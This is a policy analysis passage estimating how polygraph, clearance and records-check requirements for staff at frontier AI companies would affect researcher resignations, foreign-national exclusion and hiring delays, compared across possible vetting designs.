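Nobody appears to have asked researchers at frontier AI companies whether they would accept a clearance or a polygraph. The closest survey, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is now old. It covered American AI professionals' willingness to work on projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. The survey covered the work itself, so it is weak evidence about vetting, but it suggests that dislike of the military alone would not keep most AI professionals out of classified projects.

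In 2018, far more Google employees protested against a military contract than resigned over it. The company had agreed to help the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and according to news reports about a dozen resigned over it, or roughly one resignation for every 330 signatures.

Most of the people who signed the petition did not work on Maven and could oppose it without leaving their jobs. Google also announced within months that it would not renew the contract, so people who might have resigned later no longer had a reason to. Jet Propulsion Laboratory staff were in a similar position while a court order protected them from background checks. A polygraph rule would be more personal than a contract for another team's work, and could provoke more resignations among those it covered. Even so, the Google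 figures are a reason not to use petition signatures to predict departures.

Staff at OpenAI have also complained that security was too weak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some raised concerns with the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described the complaints and said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

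### Researchers who could not get a clearance

Some AI researchers would lose access to sensitive work under a clearance rule even if they were willing to be vetted. The Institute for Law & AI, in a report on how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, notes that much of this work would need clearances open only to US citizens. A survey of people's willingness to be vetted would miss this exclusion because it would measure only deterrence.

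AI companies do not publish the share of their staff who are foreign nationals. The best-known figure is that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That is much higher than the share who are foreign nationals, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team said in April 2026 that a considerable share of the company's employees were not US citizens, that some were Chinese, and that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. World Journal's *OpenAI工程師裝竊聽器 曝美科技公司僱到間諜的風險* includes her remarks in its summary of a Washington Post report. OpenAI wants foreign staff to get citizenship faster, which gives it a reason to stress how much it needs them, but it also has better information than outsiders.

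Researchers from China would face the greatest difficulty. According to Just Security, 38% of people who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Some now hold other passports, but those who are still Chinese citizens also face the strictest export rules. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Companies can share some of this technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for China.

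A government order can suddenly cut foreign researchers off from frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The Department lifted it on 30 June, probably too soon to reveal whether foreign researchers would leave over a lasting ban.

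### An illustration with 1,000 posts

Suppose a new law requires a counterintelligence-scope polygraph for 1,000 posts at a frontier AI company, and the people in those posts answer as Sandia's technical staff did in 1999. Then 20 would say they would resign, or 150 counting those who said "maybe". Between 90 and 320 would say they would or might seek a transfer to work that needed no test. People often do less than they say they will, so the last column shows half of each number.

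| Response among 1,000 people | Stated intention | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Resign | 20–150 | 10–75 |
| Seek a transfer | 90–320 | 45–160 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Adding the two rows would count some people twice, because someone prepared to resign would probably ask for a transfer first. Rob Easterling's discount of one half is untested, but it matters less than how the "maybes" are treated. Including them multiplies the number of resignations by 7.5, while the discount only halves it.

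Judged by headcount alone, a company the size of Anthropic could absorb even 75 departures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, says it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The 1,000 posts would be 19% of its staff, and 75 resignations would be 1.4%. If the 75 were mostly senior researchers, the damage would be far out of proportion to their number.

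A security clearance would produce a different pattern of losses. The table below shows the estimated losses if only citizens can hold the 1,000 posts and citizens resign at the halved Sandia rates of 1% to 7.5%. It includes three possible shares of foreign nationals because no company publishes the actual share.

| Foreign nationals among the 1,000 | Excluded | Citizens who resign |
|---|---|---|
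| 10% | 100 | 9–68 |
| 30% | 300 | 7–53 |
| 50% | 500 | 5–38 |

Sandia's staff were asked about the polygraph, and fewer people would probably resign over a clearance. Yet even at the polygraph's resignation rates, exclusion removes more people than resignation in every row of the table, and at least five times as many in the 30% row. A company might not lose the excluded staff altogether, because it could move them to other work. But counting only the researchers who would object to vetting is likely to miss most of the loss from a citizenship rule.

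### How AI researchers differ from weapons scientists

AI researchers who can train large models are in demand at other AI companies, start-ups and universities, whereas warhead specialists had few possible employers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers told to live at an isolated secret site in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Living at such a site is a much greater burden than a background check, but a researcher who hated the polygraph could also leave for a start-up. Because AI researchers have better offers, resignations should exceed the Sandia figures.

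Pay gives many AI researchers a reason to stay. Weapons scientists could get a raise by leaving for industry, but AI researchers often hold shares that they forfeit if they resign before a set date. Someone due to receive $2 million in shares over the next two years would lose those shares by leaving today, unless a new employer matched their value.

This hold weakens as the shares vest and employees become able to sell them. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and staff who can sell valuable shares can afford to leave on principle. The effect would be strongest among early employees, who include some of the people a company would least want to lose.

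A rule that covered only one company would hurt that company the most, because its researchers could do nearly the same work for a rival a few miles away. The Institute for Progress makes the same point about security spending, arguing that a company that invests heavily on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. The United States would lose less, since the researchers would still work for an American company. If every frontier company faced the rule, objectors could not escape it by moving to a rival, and fewer would resign. Those who did would have to leave for a start-up, a university or another country, so the United States would lose more of their work per resignation.

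Unlike Sandia's staff, most AI researchers never chose secret work. People who came to AI from universities, where they published their results, may find questions about foreign friends and finances more offensive. More current staff should therefore leave, but this effect will fade as companies hire people who expect tight security. OpenAI already trains employees to recognise spies who approach them at playgrounds or try to seduce them, and Anthropic and Google have reportedly given similar warnings.

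Researchers who believe that spies are a threat will probably resist vetting less, since experiments on hiring suggest that people accept a check more readily when they think the employer needs it. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, has said he is 90% certain that spies have already got into the big AI companies, according to NDTV. But Coxon is a prominent critic of the companies, and his former colleagues may not share his certainty. Even researchers who agree that spies are a danger may doubt that a polygraph would find them.

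Researchers of Chinese descent have an extra reason for concern after the China Initiative, in which some prosecutions of scientists collapsed. If they expect investigators to suspect them for having family in China, they may leave before anyone examines them. The Sandia percentages would then be too low for one of the largest groups in the field.

The number of posts a rule covers depends on what the rule protects, and may matter more than any of these differences. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not need direct access to a full model's weights, so the strictest measures would affect only small groups. At the rates in the illustration, a rule covering 100 people would lead to one to eight resignations.

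A rule to protect researchers' ideas would have to cover many more people than a rule to protect model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can be kept on guarded servers, while ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. At a company where anyone with access to the code can read about most projects, a rule to protect ideas would have to cover most researchers. The company could cover fewer people by dividing its work into compartments, but researchers would then find it harder to learn from each other.

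### Whether the losses would be severe

People who expect severe losses can argue that averages are misleading in a field where a few researchers make a large share of the advances. If ten people resigned and three of them led important projects, their departure could set the company back by months. Those three would probably also have the best outside offers. Tom Reitter made a similar argument at Livermore in 1999 when he predicted that the best staff would leave first.

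Vetting that drives out loyal researchers and catches no spies could also make a company's secrets less secure, because researchers who leave take years of know-how with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that valuable ideas in AI are often compact and easy to pass on. China runs programmes to recruit foreign-trained scientists, and Just Security reports that China has targeted leading researchers with no ties to the country.

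Delay is likely to hurt AI companies more than it hurt the laboratories, because the field moves faster. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If a Top Secret clearance takes six months, the field's methods become

2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 times as efficient

while the new recruit waits. Over a year they become about 2.8 times as efficient. The Institute for Law & AI gives a range of six months to more than a year for clearances that include access to closely held intelligence. A recruit who could do other useful research in the meantime would lose much less, but one who could not would start with outdated knowledge.

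Some evidence suggests that few researchers would leave over polygraph and vetting requirements. The weapons laboratories lost specialists at about their usual rate after polygraph testing began, and very few of the Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven resigned. If frontier companies limited the requirements to a small core of staff and gave objectors good work elsewhere in the company, most would probably stay.

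Whether vetting is worth these losses depends on how much theft it prevents. For a rough estimate, suppose that replacing each person who resigns takes a year, and that a successful theft does as much harm as losing a full year of the group's work. If 10 to 75 of 1,000 researchers resign, the group loses 1% to 7.5% of a year's work. Vetting then breaks even if it lowers the chance of a theft by 1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on how many resign.

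Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think theft could save an adversary years of work. If the harm equaled three years' work, the break-even reduction would fall to 0.3 to 2.5 points. If a citizenship rule also removed 300 foreign nationals and the company took a year to replace their work, it would lose the work of 307 to 353 people. The break-even reduction would then rise to 31 to 35 points if the harm equaled one year's work, or 10 to 12 points if it equaled three.

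Nobody knows how far vetting would reduce the chance of theft at an AI company. The National Research Council found no scientific evidence that polygraph screening deters spies, and there are no precise figures for how many researchers would resign or how much harm a theft would do. A modest security benefit could justify losing a few objectors, but a rule that shut out a third of the research staff would have to prevent a great deal of theft to be justified. The evidence favours the prediction that few researchers would be lost under a narrow rule that does not depend on citizenship. It offers much less reassurance about a rule that covers most researchers or excludes foreigners, because none of the workforces studied faced a comparable one.

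### Comparing the possible designs

| Design | Likely main loss | Likely delay | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records check | Few people fail; some may object if it covers everyone | Weeks | Companies can do it now, subject to state law |
| Clearance for a small core | Foreign nationals, drug users and people who will not wait | Several months to over a year | A government sponsor and a need for classified information |
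| Counterintelligence-scope polygraph | People who distrust the test, and some false positives | Additional time for the test and any retests | Government testing for classified work, or a new law |
| Full-scope polygraph | People who fail or expect to fail | Months to a year | Government testing for classified work, or a new law |

Records checks would probably drive away the fewest people. Very few biologists fail the FBI's check for work with dangerous germs. That check excludes citizens of some countries, but a company could leave out that rule. The company would need to ask only what each job required, or it might provoke a lawsuit like the one at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A records check would miss a spy with a clean record.

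Just Security proposes a closer review of foreign contacts that would not exclude people by nationality. The review would cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business ties. For a researcher born in China, regular visits home might be enough to prompt further questions, so the review would still burden some staff more than others.

California law complicates such reviews because an employer that pays an outside firm for this type of report must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared" with a candidate. Just Security proposes letting the government keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation. That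 might protect sources, but a researcher could lose access to a project without learning why.

Clearing a small core of staff would give a company a thorough investigation of each of them and let its security staff see secret intelligence about threats. The loss of recruits and staff would depend mainly on how many foreign nationals held the posts. The drug rules would add to the losses. The Institute for Law & AI warns that they may disqualify or discourage people in places like Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. A company could limit these losses by deciding which posts need clearances before filling them, and by letting recruits work on less sensitive projects while they wait.

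A counterintelligence-scope polygraph leaves out questions about drugs, but it adds a test that many scientists regard as invalid. At the Energy Department's expected 2% rate of positive results, about 20 of 1,000 people would need further questioning, and nearly all of them would be innocent. The company would also lose 10 to 75 people to resignation.

Better equipment may not solve this problem. The Pentagon has requested $6.42 million for fiscal year 2027 to develop a contactless polygraph that uses AI to help score the results. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* notes that the agency in charge has published no evidence that machine learning can overcome the method's basic limits. A contactless test might be more comfortable, but fear could still produce readings similar to those of lying.

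An AI company would probably lose the most researchers by requiring a full-scope polygraph. About a third of FBI applicants fail the polygraph, and the same rate among 1,000 AI researchers would mean about 340 failures, several times the highest number of resignations in the illustration. Researchers might do better than FBI applicants, but some would fail on questions about drugs and crime even though their past has little to do with whether they would steal a model.
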